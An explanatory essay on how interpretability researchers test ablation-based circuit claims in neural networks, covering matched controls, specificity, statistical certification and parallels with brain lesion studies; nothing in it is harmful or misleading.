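Ablating a circuit might ruin a model's performance on a task even if the circuit has no special role in that task. Ablating any other set of parts that large might do the same, or the circuit might consist of parts that the model needs for everything. To rule out these possibilities, researchers need controls that show what score to expect if the circuit has no special role.

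### Another task's circuit as a control

Li and Subramani studied six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science exam questions. They used five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

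They compared the circuit both with a matched control, made up of random parts from outside it, and with the circuits for the other five tasks:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of intact network

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose a model gets 90% of addition problems right. Its accuracy falls to 80% with the control ablated, to 20% with the addition circuit ablated, and to an average of 21% with another task's circuit ablated. Necessity is high, at (80 − 20) ÷ 90, or 67%. But the specificity gap is only 1 point, because ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 69. Another task's circuit, such as the one for science questions, would therefore have looked about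 as important for addition.

The real results were similar for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani ranked parts with integrated gradients and relevance patching, which both estimate the effects of ablations without running each one.

| Parts | Ranking method | Specificity gap | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
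| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

With integrated gradients, circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average necessity of 56%. Removing a task's circuit damaged that task much more than removing random parts did, but hardly more than removing other tasks' circuits. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

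The neuron-level circuits were specific, except on the name task, where ablating the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But they were inconsistent across examples. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example recurred often enough to belong to the task's circuit, so the circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on any one problem.

The parts included in the circuits of heads and MLP blocks also seemed to depend more on the ranking method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

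Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. These blocks may do work that every task requires. If so, the circuits are right to include them, but the damage from ablating them is little evidence of how the model adds. Earlier studies had taken shared parts as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. That inference looks weak now that addition and science questions also share most of their parts. Addition did have some parts of its own. Ablating the parts of its circuit that were outside another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

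### An audit of single-head ablations

Controls don't help if the ablation overwrites the wrong thing. The audit *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) reports such an error in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each head in a layer produces a list of numbers, and the layer mixes these lists before writing to the residual stream. The code zeroed a slice of the mixed output instead of one head's list.

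Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 5, and it writes their sum and difference, (8, −2). Ablating the first head should give (5, −5). Zeroing the first number after mixing gives (0, −2), which removes part of each head's contribution and so isolates neither head. On a task that involved copying a repeated sequence of words, this faulty ablation and the correct one gave almost unrelated estimates of the heads' importance (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

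The choice of score also mattered. GPT-2 small copied the right word in 99.5% of cases but typically gave it a probability of only about 44%, and a large fall in this probability could leave accuracy unchanged. On an arithmetic task used for comparison, the model's accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. Any head that affected copying would therefore have seemed specific to copying if judged by accuracy. Huang avoided both problems by using the logarithm of the probability of the right answer.

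Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. Ablating one of these heads reduced the probability of the right word by about a third on average. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, and neither did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five.

It is less clear whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying. Ablating them had a larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 examples, 27.4% did. DistilGPT2, a smaller model, easily passed the same test. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports only the claim that ablating these heads harms copying.

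### Damage from the disturbance itself

Ablation changes the residual stream, and some points in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control for this. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, a mechanism that processes a sequence step by step.

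Suppose a block's output is (4, 1, 0) and its average output is (1, 1, 1). Mean ablation then adds (−3, 0, 1) to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a different order, such as (1, −3, 0). This change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia subtracted the control's damage from the real ablation's damage and called the difference the content effect.

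In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost the same amount, and the average content effect lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Ranking the blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly have shown how fragile the network is at each block's position.

The same control did find content effects in two classifiers without Mamba, up to 4.2 points in one and up to 1.0 in the other. The contrast with MambaVision is partly because ablating a single block does so little damage there. Relative to total damage, MambaVision's content effects were about as large as the second classifier's. The second classifier's average effect was only 0.07 points because positive effects in some blocks largely cancelled negative effects in others.

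Testing blocks one at a time also missed their combined effect. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances to all six lowered it by 7.8 points. The remaining 12.8 points depended on what the blocks had computed, although the single-block tests had shown almost no such dependence.

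Shuffling isn't always a fair comparison, because it can put large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of one classifier, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the test on MambaVision by flipping signs at random, which leaves every number in its own channel, and got nearly the same result. Nobody has yet shown how much of the damage in published language-model circuits would remain under such a control.

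### Formal tests of the circuit hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for circuits into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to have the higher task score. The tolerance they chose allows the circuit to win on 40–60% of inputs.
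- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full network's score.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit is as dispensable as one from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and to four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. One of the four, the greater-than circuit, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

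| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. But passing only means that the test detected no significant fault, which is more likely with fewer data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real fault. Unlike many scores, the equivalence test usefully rejects a circuit that beats the network on most inputs. But a circuit that does much better than the network on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would still pass, because the differences cancel out.

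The name-task and greater-than circuits matched the network's scores significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections, so the failures don't mean that the circuits were arbitrary. This control is easier to beat than it sounds, though. If a task needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it contains all 20 only 12% of the time. The minimality test was more revealing, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-task circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the network.

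They also found that the damage from ablating a circuit can be misleading. When activations from paired prompts were used as replacements, ablating the name-task or greater-than circuit changed the score more than ablating the entire network did. Harmful components can produce this pattern. In the example where P, Q and R contribute +3, +1 and −1 to the logit difference, ablating P and Q lowers it by 4, while ablating all three lowers it by only 3.

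### Worst-case inputs

A circuit may match the network on most inputs and fail badly on a few. For each of three circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's on all million pairs. The KL divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

| Circuit | Average | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Largest |
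|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are high, perhaps partly because the replacement prompts differed from the originals in more ways than in earlier tests. The worst cases are useful mainly for what they have in common. In the name task, they often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic contexts activate other parts of the network.

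For the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" even though that word wasn't in the original prompt. The word could have come only from activations outside the circuit, so the parts of the network outside it can't be irrelevant. The greater-than circuit did better, and its most probable answer matched the network's in all ten of its worst cases.

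Random sampling can bound how common bad cases are, but it can't rule them out. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 1,282 random inputs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the divergence that holds for at least 95% of inputs. A failure that affects one input in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

How many tests does an average need? In July 2026, Asiaee proposed Certified Interventional Fidelity, a set of statistical methods for this question. A researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and in what proportions. The score is then an average over both:

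score = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x and interventions i drawn in the stated proportions

Here Y is the result of one test, scored from 0 to 1. For example, Y could be 1 if an explanation correctly predicts the network's output after a swap and 0 if it doesn't.

A score can depend heavily on the interventions used in the test. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified and full networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A report of "99% fidelity" is therefore incomplete without the swap probability.

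If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, the number that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ is

n = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

A margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence requires n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 ÷ 0.0008, or about 4,600 tests. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

The guarantee fails if the researcher computes a new 95% interval after every batch and stops at the first one that lies entirely above 90%. This gives more than the nominal chance of approving a circuit whose true score is below 90%. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the true score, however often the researcher checks. The simplest version has a margin of about ±0.048 after 4,600 tests and needs about 31,000 tests to reach ±0.02. A more elaborate version gives narrower intervals when the results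 vary little, and it cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

Researchers may also run more of the interventions they expect to fail, provided they weight the results so that the average isn't distorted. If a kind of swap makes up 1% of the stated interventions but 10% of those run, each of its results counts a tenth as much. In Asiaee's experiments, this approach didn't reliably reduce the number of tests needed. Choosing the best of many circuits requires another correction. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction raises the number of tests from 4,600 to about 10,400 per candidate.

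For circuits, Asiaee used a recovery score. The network runs on an altered prompt, but the circuit's activations come from the original prompt:

recovery = (score with circuit restored − score on altered prompt) ÷ (score on original prompt − score on altered prompt)

Recovery scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1, so a circuit that recovers 150% on every input gets the same perfect score as one that matches the intact network exactly. This clipping does prevent a surplus on one input from hiding a shortfall on another. If a circuit recovers 150% on half the inputs and 50% on the rest, the plain average is 100%, but the clipped average is 75%. Asiaee's method works with any bounded score, so a researcher could instead average the distance from 100%, capped at some maximum, to detect both surpluses and shortfalls.

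A narrow interval also doesn't distinguish between circuits that all score well. On the name task, Asiaee tested five circuits with 3 to 13 heads. Their recovery scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, and all five were certified to exceed 0.95, including one with only three heads, all name movers. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish that the score measures the right thing.

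### Stating the assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed a format for stating causal claims and the assumptions behind them. Authors would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and name the method that supports it. In a separate section, they would list the assumptions, say how each could be tested or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

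Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task: the circuit includes every pathway the network uses for the task, swapping activations doesn't open other pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. A paper can examine an assumption without giving it a heading, and Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first. They searched for subsets that break the circuit's completeness and found large gaps.

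Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, and neither found a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. A stronger reason to disclose assumptions is that readers could match each one to a control. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate.

| Possible failure | Control that can reveal it |
|---|---|
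| Ablating any parts of this number and kind does as much damage | Matched random set |
| Every task needs these parts | Ablating other tasks' circuits |
| This point in the network is fragile to any disturbance | Size-matched shuffled disturbance |
| The code ablates the wrong values | Checking which activations change |
| The score is too close to its floor or ceiling to move | Log-probability or another graded score |
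| The selection fitted chance patterns in the sample | Held-out inputs |
| The circuit includes unnecessary connections | Minimality test |
| The circuit usually outperforms the network | Equivalence test |
| The average hides rare, severe failures | Search for worst-case inputs |
| The result is due to chance or to stopping at a good moment | Confidence sequence |

The circuit that pruning found for a nonsense pronoun task would have passed several of these controls. It would probably have kept its score on held-out sentences and beaten random sets of the same size, and a confidence sequence would only have estimated its misleading score more precisely. It would have failed the equivalence test, because it does far better at the nonsense task than the network does. But a circuit that matches the network's scores by using a different rule would pass even that test.

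## How far does the comparison with brain lesion studies hold?

Researchers used ablation to study brains long before they applied it to artificial networks. Neurologists recorded which abilities patients lost after a stroke or injury, and experimenters removed or silenced parts of animals' brains. Neuroscientists call such damage a lesion. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but a lesion can show that the region is necessary for it. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what else a lesion can show, and much of that dispute also applies to circuits in artificial networks.

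### Single and double dissociations

A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks depend on different parts of the brain, because one task may demand more of the same part. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows someone to walk normally but not to run, even though walking also uses the knee.

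Two patients with opposite patterns of impairment form a double dissociation, which many neuropsychologists have treated as the best initial evidence for separate modules. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a classic pair, KT and WB. KT could read all regular and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, while WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has one route for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words, and that each patient had lost a different one.

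Some double dissociations arise from damage to a single resource that both tasks depend on. For example, as damage increases, performance on task 1 may fall early and then level off, while performance on task 2 holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, light damage | 60% | 90% |
| Patient B, heavy damage | 40% | 10% |

Patient A does better on task 2 than on task 1, and patient B shows the opposite pattern, although the brain has no separate modules for the two tasks. We can tell that this pattern doesn't require separate modules because A does better than B on both tasks. The same explanation doesn't work for KT and WB, because each could read something that the other couldn't.

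Li and Subramani used similar reasoning when they ablated one task's circuit and measured the damage to other tasks. The same artefact could arise there if one circuit were much larger than the other, since ablating it would damage the network more.

### Does the rest of the brain work as before?

Researchers usually infer what a damaged region did by assuming that the undamaged regions still work as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general. Suppose one part of a brain stores what things look like, another stores what they do, and each helps to activate the other. Damage to the first part could then make it hard to recall what an animal does, even though the second part is intact.

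Farah examined selective problems with knowledge of living things, shifting visual attention and consciously recognising faces. In all three cases, she found that dropping the locality assumption gave a more plausible account of the normal brain. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how her computational models violated the assumption and did not find her argument rigorous enough to assess.

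The assumption holds only partly for an artificial network. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so every remaining part still computes the same function of its inputs. But ablation can change those inputs, and therefore the part's output, which is how self-repair can occur without any learning. In a brain, the remaining regions may also change how they respond to a given input.

How suddenly the damage occurs also matters. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned a skilled movement. The movement deteriorated badly, although rats recover such skills spontaneously after permanent lesions of the same area. Songbirds showed the same discrepancy when the researchers silenced an area called Nif. Losing Nif suddenly disturbed a downstream area that controls song, but after a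 permanent lesion this disturbance faded within days as the song recovered.

Ablating part of a language model is more like the sudden silencing, because the network has no time to adjust. A fall in the task score could mean that the part supplied something necessary for the task, or that later parts malfunctioned because its usual output was suddenly missing. Neuroscientists can wait to see whether the deficit lasts, but interpretability researchers have to choose a less disruptive replacement value or compare the damage with that caused by an equally large disturbance.

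Researchers could also retrain the ablated network, but good performance after retraining wouldn't show that the original network could do without the removed part. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks can relearn quickly from the information that remains.

Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues (2019), in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience*, defend permanent lesions partly because they provide evidence unavailable from reversible silencing. If a deficit persists after the brain has had time to adjust, it is less likely to come from a temporary disturbance elsewhere in the brain. This defence doesn't apply to ordinary network ablations, which give the network no chance to adjust.

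### Double dissociations without separate modules

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used an artificial network to challenge the inference from double dissociations to modules. The network read words by mapping their letters to semantic features, such as whether something is soft or alive, and then mapping those features to sounds. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the semantic units to correct errors in the meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they benefited more from the clean-up.

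In Plaut's network, removing connections on the path from letters to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. Patients show a similar contrast. One patient described by Bullinaria read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. By standard reasoning, abstract and concrete words would belong to separate modules, but every word in Plaut's network uses both sets of connections.

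Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes the "without modularity" in Plaut's title. The two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so someone could reasonably call them modules, though not modules for abstract and concrete words. He suggests avoiding the word "module". On this view, the double dissociation correctly shows that the network has parts with different roles, but it is a mistake to name those roles after the tasks that reveal them.

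It is easy to make the same mistake with circuits. If ablating some heads lowers accuracy much more on addition than on multiple-choice questions, the heads may do something that addition relies on more heavily, such as comparing distant tokens, and have nothing to do with numbers.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. Malharin and colleagues trained ten versions of a simpler reading network, made ten copies of each and removed random connections from all 100. When they removed connections between letters and meaning, most of the networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single site, because the traditional standard requires only one case in each direction. Damage to the connections among the semantic units produced almost only deficits on concrete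 words.

That standard looks very lenient when there are 100 patients to choose from. Suppose damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About two patients in 100 will then do better on task 1 by more than 10 points, and about two will do better on task 2 by as much. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make this argument using a network with only one mechanism, and attribute its apparent double dissociations to the tails of a bell curve.

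Network size also affects whether damage produces a double dissociation. Bullinaria found that in networks with few hidden units, removing one unit could change the output drastically, so each unit acted almost like a module. When he used larger networks, the double dissociations usually became single ones. But he also found that a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation if some of its training items are irregular and frequent while others are regular and rare. Chater concludes that, in general, double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits.

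Interpretability researchers can rule out chance more easily than neuropsychologists can, because they can ablate a thousand random sets of heads in the same network for comparison, as Huang did. A neuropsychologist who finds one striking patient can't make comparison lesions in that patient's brain.

### When damage helps

In cats, removing the visual cortex on one side causes blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1960s, James Sprague found that removing part of the midbrain on the other side restored some of the lost vision. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. One theory is that the first lesion leaves a healthy region under too much inhibition from a competing region, which the second lesion removes.

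*Paradoxical functional facilitation in brain–behaviour research* (Kapur, 1996) reviews improvements after brain damage. These include cases in which a lesion restored a lost ability and others in which performance rose above normal. The above-normal cases resemble the gains from ablating harmful heads.

The Sprague effect is a problem for anyone who ablates parts one at a time. After the first lesion, vision seems to depend on the damaged cortex, yet a second lesion elsewhere in the brain restores some vision while the cortex is still missing. Researchers still don't fully understand the mechanism in animals, but artificial systems can show how such effects arise.

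### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies neuroscientists' methods to the chip that ran early Atari games. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its transistors up to the instructions it executes. A simulation based on microscope images reproduces all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

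Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Fewer than 400 mattered for some games but not others. Some of these stopped only one game, which might suggest that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors".

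Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor carries out a simple operation, such as a step in adding two numbers, and removing it stops a game that needs that operation. The transistor isn't specific to that game, and the result probably wouldn't generalise to other games.

A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* and another whose removal stops only *Space Invaders* form a perfect double dissociation. The specificity gap, as Li and Subramani measure it, would be the full 100 percentage points. This control for specificity would correctly show that each game depends on its own transistor, but not what the transistor does.

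The study also shows that cleaner experiments don't solve this problem. Jonas and Kording learned little about how the simulated chip works, even though it is deterministic and never recovers or relearns, and they could remove any single transistor without touching its neighbours.

Part of the difficulty was that Jonas and Kording measured only whether a game started, which involves an enormous number of operations. They suggest that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Suppose someone claims that a transistor passes on the digit carried from one column to the next in decimal addition. If so, removing it should spoil 7 + 5 but not 2 + 3, and testing individual sums could refute the claim. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions start from a claim of this kind, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately removed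 transistors without one. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring functions from a list of deficits than against testing a detailed explanation.

### Lesioning a small game-playing network

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied a network of 19 neurons that plays *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm chose its connections and their weights. The network receives 12 numbers that summarise two successive frames of the game and chooses one of six actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. It scored only 175 when its input was noise instead of the game, so it had learned a little about the game.

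They first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time, using 512 samples for each. Among the neurons, silencing either of two input neurons did the most harm, and silencing either of two others raised the score. Among the connections, the most damaging cut was to one that ran from a neuron back to itself, yet silencing that neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The network couldn't relearn, so recovery couldn't explain the contradiction.

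They then lesioned parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a group's result among its members:

Shapley value = average of (score with the part present − score with it absent), taken over random orders of removing the parts

There are too many combinations to test them all, so they used 1,000 random orders. This analysis ranked the puzzling neuron as the most important and attributed its importance to its connection with itself. It also gave a large negative value to a connection from an input neuron to that neuron, although that connection had seemed unimportant when they cut it alone.

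Recordings of the network's activity showed why. The neuron stands for the action "do nothing". The input drives it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the neuron becomes so active that the network keeps doing nothing and the player gets shot. If the driving input is missing as well, the neuron stays quiet and the network can play again. Silencing the whole neuron is harmless for much the same reason.

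A simplified version with a score of 300 for normal play and 100 for doing nothing shows how the two methods differ.

| Self-connection | Driving input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 300 |
| Cut | Present | 100 |
| Present | Cut | 300 |
| Cut | Cut | 300 |

Cutting only the self-connection lowers the score by 200 points, and cutting only the driving input doesn't change it. To calculate the Shapley values, we also need the effect of each connection when the other is missing. The self-connection adds 200 points when the driving input is present and 0 when it is missing, so its Shapley value is the average, 100. The driving input adds 0 points when the self-connection is present and subtracts 200 when it is missing, so its Shapley value is −100.

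This is a small version of the Sprague effect, and it requires only inhibition and competition between two actions. It also shows that the conclusion can depend on whether researchers ablate a whole part or one of its connections, as it did for the circuit in the name task.

Whether the results of single lesions are biased, as Fakhar and Hilgetag say, depends on the question. The driving input does no harm in the intact network because the self-connection limits its effect. Its negative Shapley value comes from damaged networks in which the self-connection is missing. A single lesion correctly shows what would happen if the driving input were removed, but understanding how the network avoids doing nothing requires combinations of lesions.

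Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions. However, the Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation. This complicates the usual advice to confirm a finding with a different measure, because two measures of the same single lesions agreed without revealing the interaction.

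Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. The 19 neurons have 524,288 subsets, while the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers have to sample combinations or search for revealing ones, as Wang and colleagues did in their completeness test. Even a precise Shapley value would show only how much a part contributes. Fakhar and Hilgetag still had to look at the neurons' activity to find out what the important connections did.

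### Lesion maps that look alike

Human lesion studies have a similar specificity problem, because damage in different places can cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) points out that amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the region most closely associated with memory. Since 2015, researchers have used lesion network mapping to look for a network that such scattered lesions have in common.

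The method uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people to estimate how strongly activity in each brain region correlates with activity in every other region. Researchers look up the regions correlated with the site of each patient's lesion, then combine the results across patients with the same condition. More than 200 published studies have used the method, and some clinical trials have used the resulting maps to choose where to stimulate the brain.

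In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reported that maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and many other conditions look much the same. They showed that the procedure reduces to adding up rows of one table:

map for a condition = sum of the table's rows for the patients' lesion sites

A made-up table with four lesion sites shows the problem. One region, the hub, is correlated with almost everything.

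| Lesion site | Correlation with hub | With region X | With region Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **Condition A (sites 1 and 2)** | **1.1** | **0.3** | **0.3** |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Condition B (sites 3 and 4)** | **1.1** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

The conditions share no lesion sites, but both maps point to the hub. As the lesions become more scattered, the map approaches the sum of the whole table, a sum that is the same for every condition.

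For one published map, van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced the patients' lesions with random ones 1,000 times, and the median correlation between the original map and the random maps was 0.84. They also compared 78 maps with maps from random lesions, and 70 did not differ significantly even by a lenient standard. The critique therefore found that most results were not specific, for a reason built into the method.

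The method's developers disagree about how serious this is. Aaron Boes told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that his group already compares patients with well-matched groups who share the nonspecific pattern. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, April 2026) reported that two other proponents, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, had reanalysed their data and found maps specific to particular conditions. They argue that van den Heuvel's team left out specificity tests that the method requires. Van den Heuvel doubts that any such test can solve the underlying problem. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, thinks both sides are partly right, since maps can be very similar and still contain some information about the condition. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since worked on a version of the method with a null model,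 which serves the same purpose as a matched control.

The dispute resembles the one over circuits that overlap across tasks. In Li and Subramani's study, circuits that one method found for different tasks had more in common than circuits that two methods found for the same task. In both fields, whatever the analyses share can determine much of the result, and comparing the result only with zero won't reveal this.

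But the critique isn't evidence against lesion studies in general. Lesion network mapping uses scans of healthy people to predict which regions a lesion should affect, and never measures how activity changes in the damaged brains. A circuit test does run the damaged network, so its results can't reduce to a table of correlations in the same way.

### What a network allows that a brain doesn't

| | Lesion in a brain | Ablation in a network |
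|---|---|---|
| Extent | Often irregular, and may include several regions | Exactly the chosen activations, if the code is correct |
| Repetition | Few lesions per brain, mostly irreversible | Any number, on the same network and the same input |
| Performance before damage | Often unknown in patients | Available for every input |
| Replacement for the lost signal | None | Zero, an average or the signal from another input |
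| Response of the remaining parts | Immediate changes, then possible recovery and relearning | Immediate changes only, unless someone retrains the network |
| What researchers can observe | A small part of the activity | Every activation and weight |

Patients rarely take a full set of tests before a stroke, so neuropsychologists usually compare them with healthy people. The comparison shows whether a patient performs worse than expected, but not which answers the patient would have given before the stroke. Researchers can compare a network's outputs on every input before and after ablation. If they report only the change in average accuracy, they lose one of the main advantages of studying a network.

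Exact repetition also makes a null result more informative. A patient may retain an ability because the lesion missed part of a region, the brain relearned the task, or the patient's brain was unusual to begin with. None of these explains why a network with fixed weights performs well after an ablation, though a backup that was already in the network could.

Resample ablation has no counterpart among lesions, so lesion studies offer little guidance on whether to prefer it to zero ablation. A lesion stops a region from sending its normal signals, much as zero ablation does. With resampling, the part still sends a normal signal, but one from another input. The two methods can give opposite results, as in Redwood's example with three modules.

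An even more basic difference is that lesion studies mostly test whether a small part of the brain is needed, while the usual circuit test is often about whether a small part of the network is enough. A neuroscientist could not remove 99% of a brain and expect the remaining 1% to keep reading words. Whatever credibility lesion studies have therefore doesn't carry over to a good score on such a circuit test. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact is closer to a lesion.

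### Inferring a mechanism from matching performance

Neuroscientists also use artificial networks as models of the brain, and they often judge a model by how well its behaviour or activity matches a person's. Guest and Martin (2023) express these arguments in formal logic in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Concluding that a network works as the brain does because their performance matches is affirming the consequent, the same fallacy as inferring an explanation from a preserved output.

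Unlike a network used as a model of the brain, a circuit consists of parts and weights from the network it is supposed to explain. This makes it more plausible that the circuit works as the network does, but doesn't guarantee it, since the pruned circuits in which nodes changed their roles also consisted of the network's own parts.

Matching a network's performance is stronger evidence for a causal model when the match also holds after damage. If the model predicts which words the network will misread after losing one connection, and which different words it will misread after losing another, fewer rival mechanisms will fit. Bullinaria describes models of reading that pass a test of this kind. When damaged, they tend to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, as patients with KT's condition do. Matching the kinds of error is harder than matching the overall error rate, though a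 model can still produce the right errors through the wrong mechanism.

### Which conclusions carry over

Like a brain lesion, ablation can show that a part is necessary for a task. The evidence can be better in a network because researchers can overwrite exactly that part, rule out relearning and repeat the test on any input. But the evidence covers only the kind of ablation they used and the inputs they tried. It also doesn't show that the part performs the task itself, just as a brain region can be necessary because it keeps another region working.

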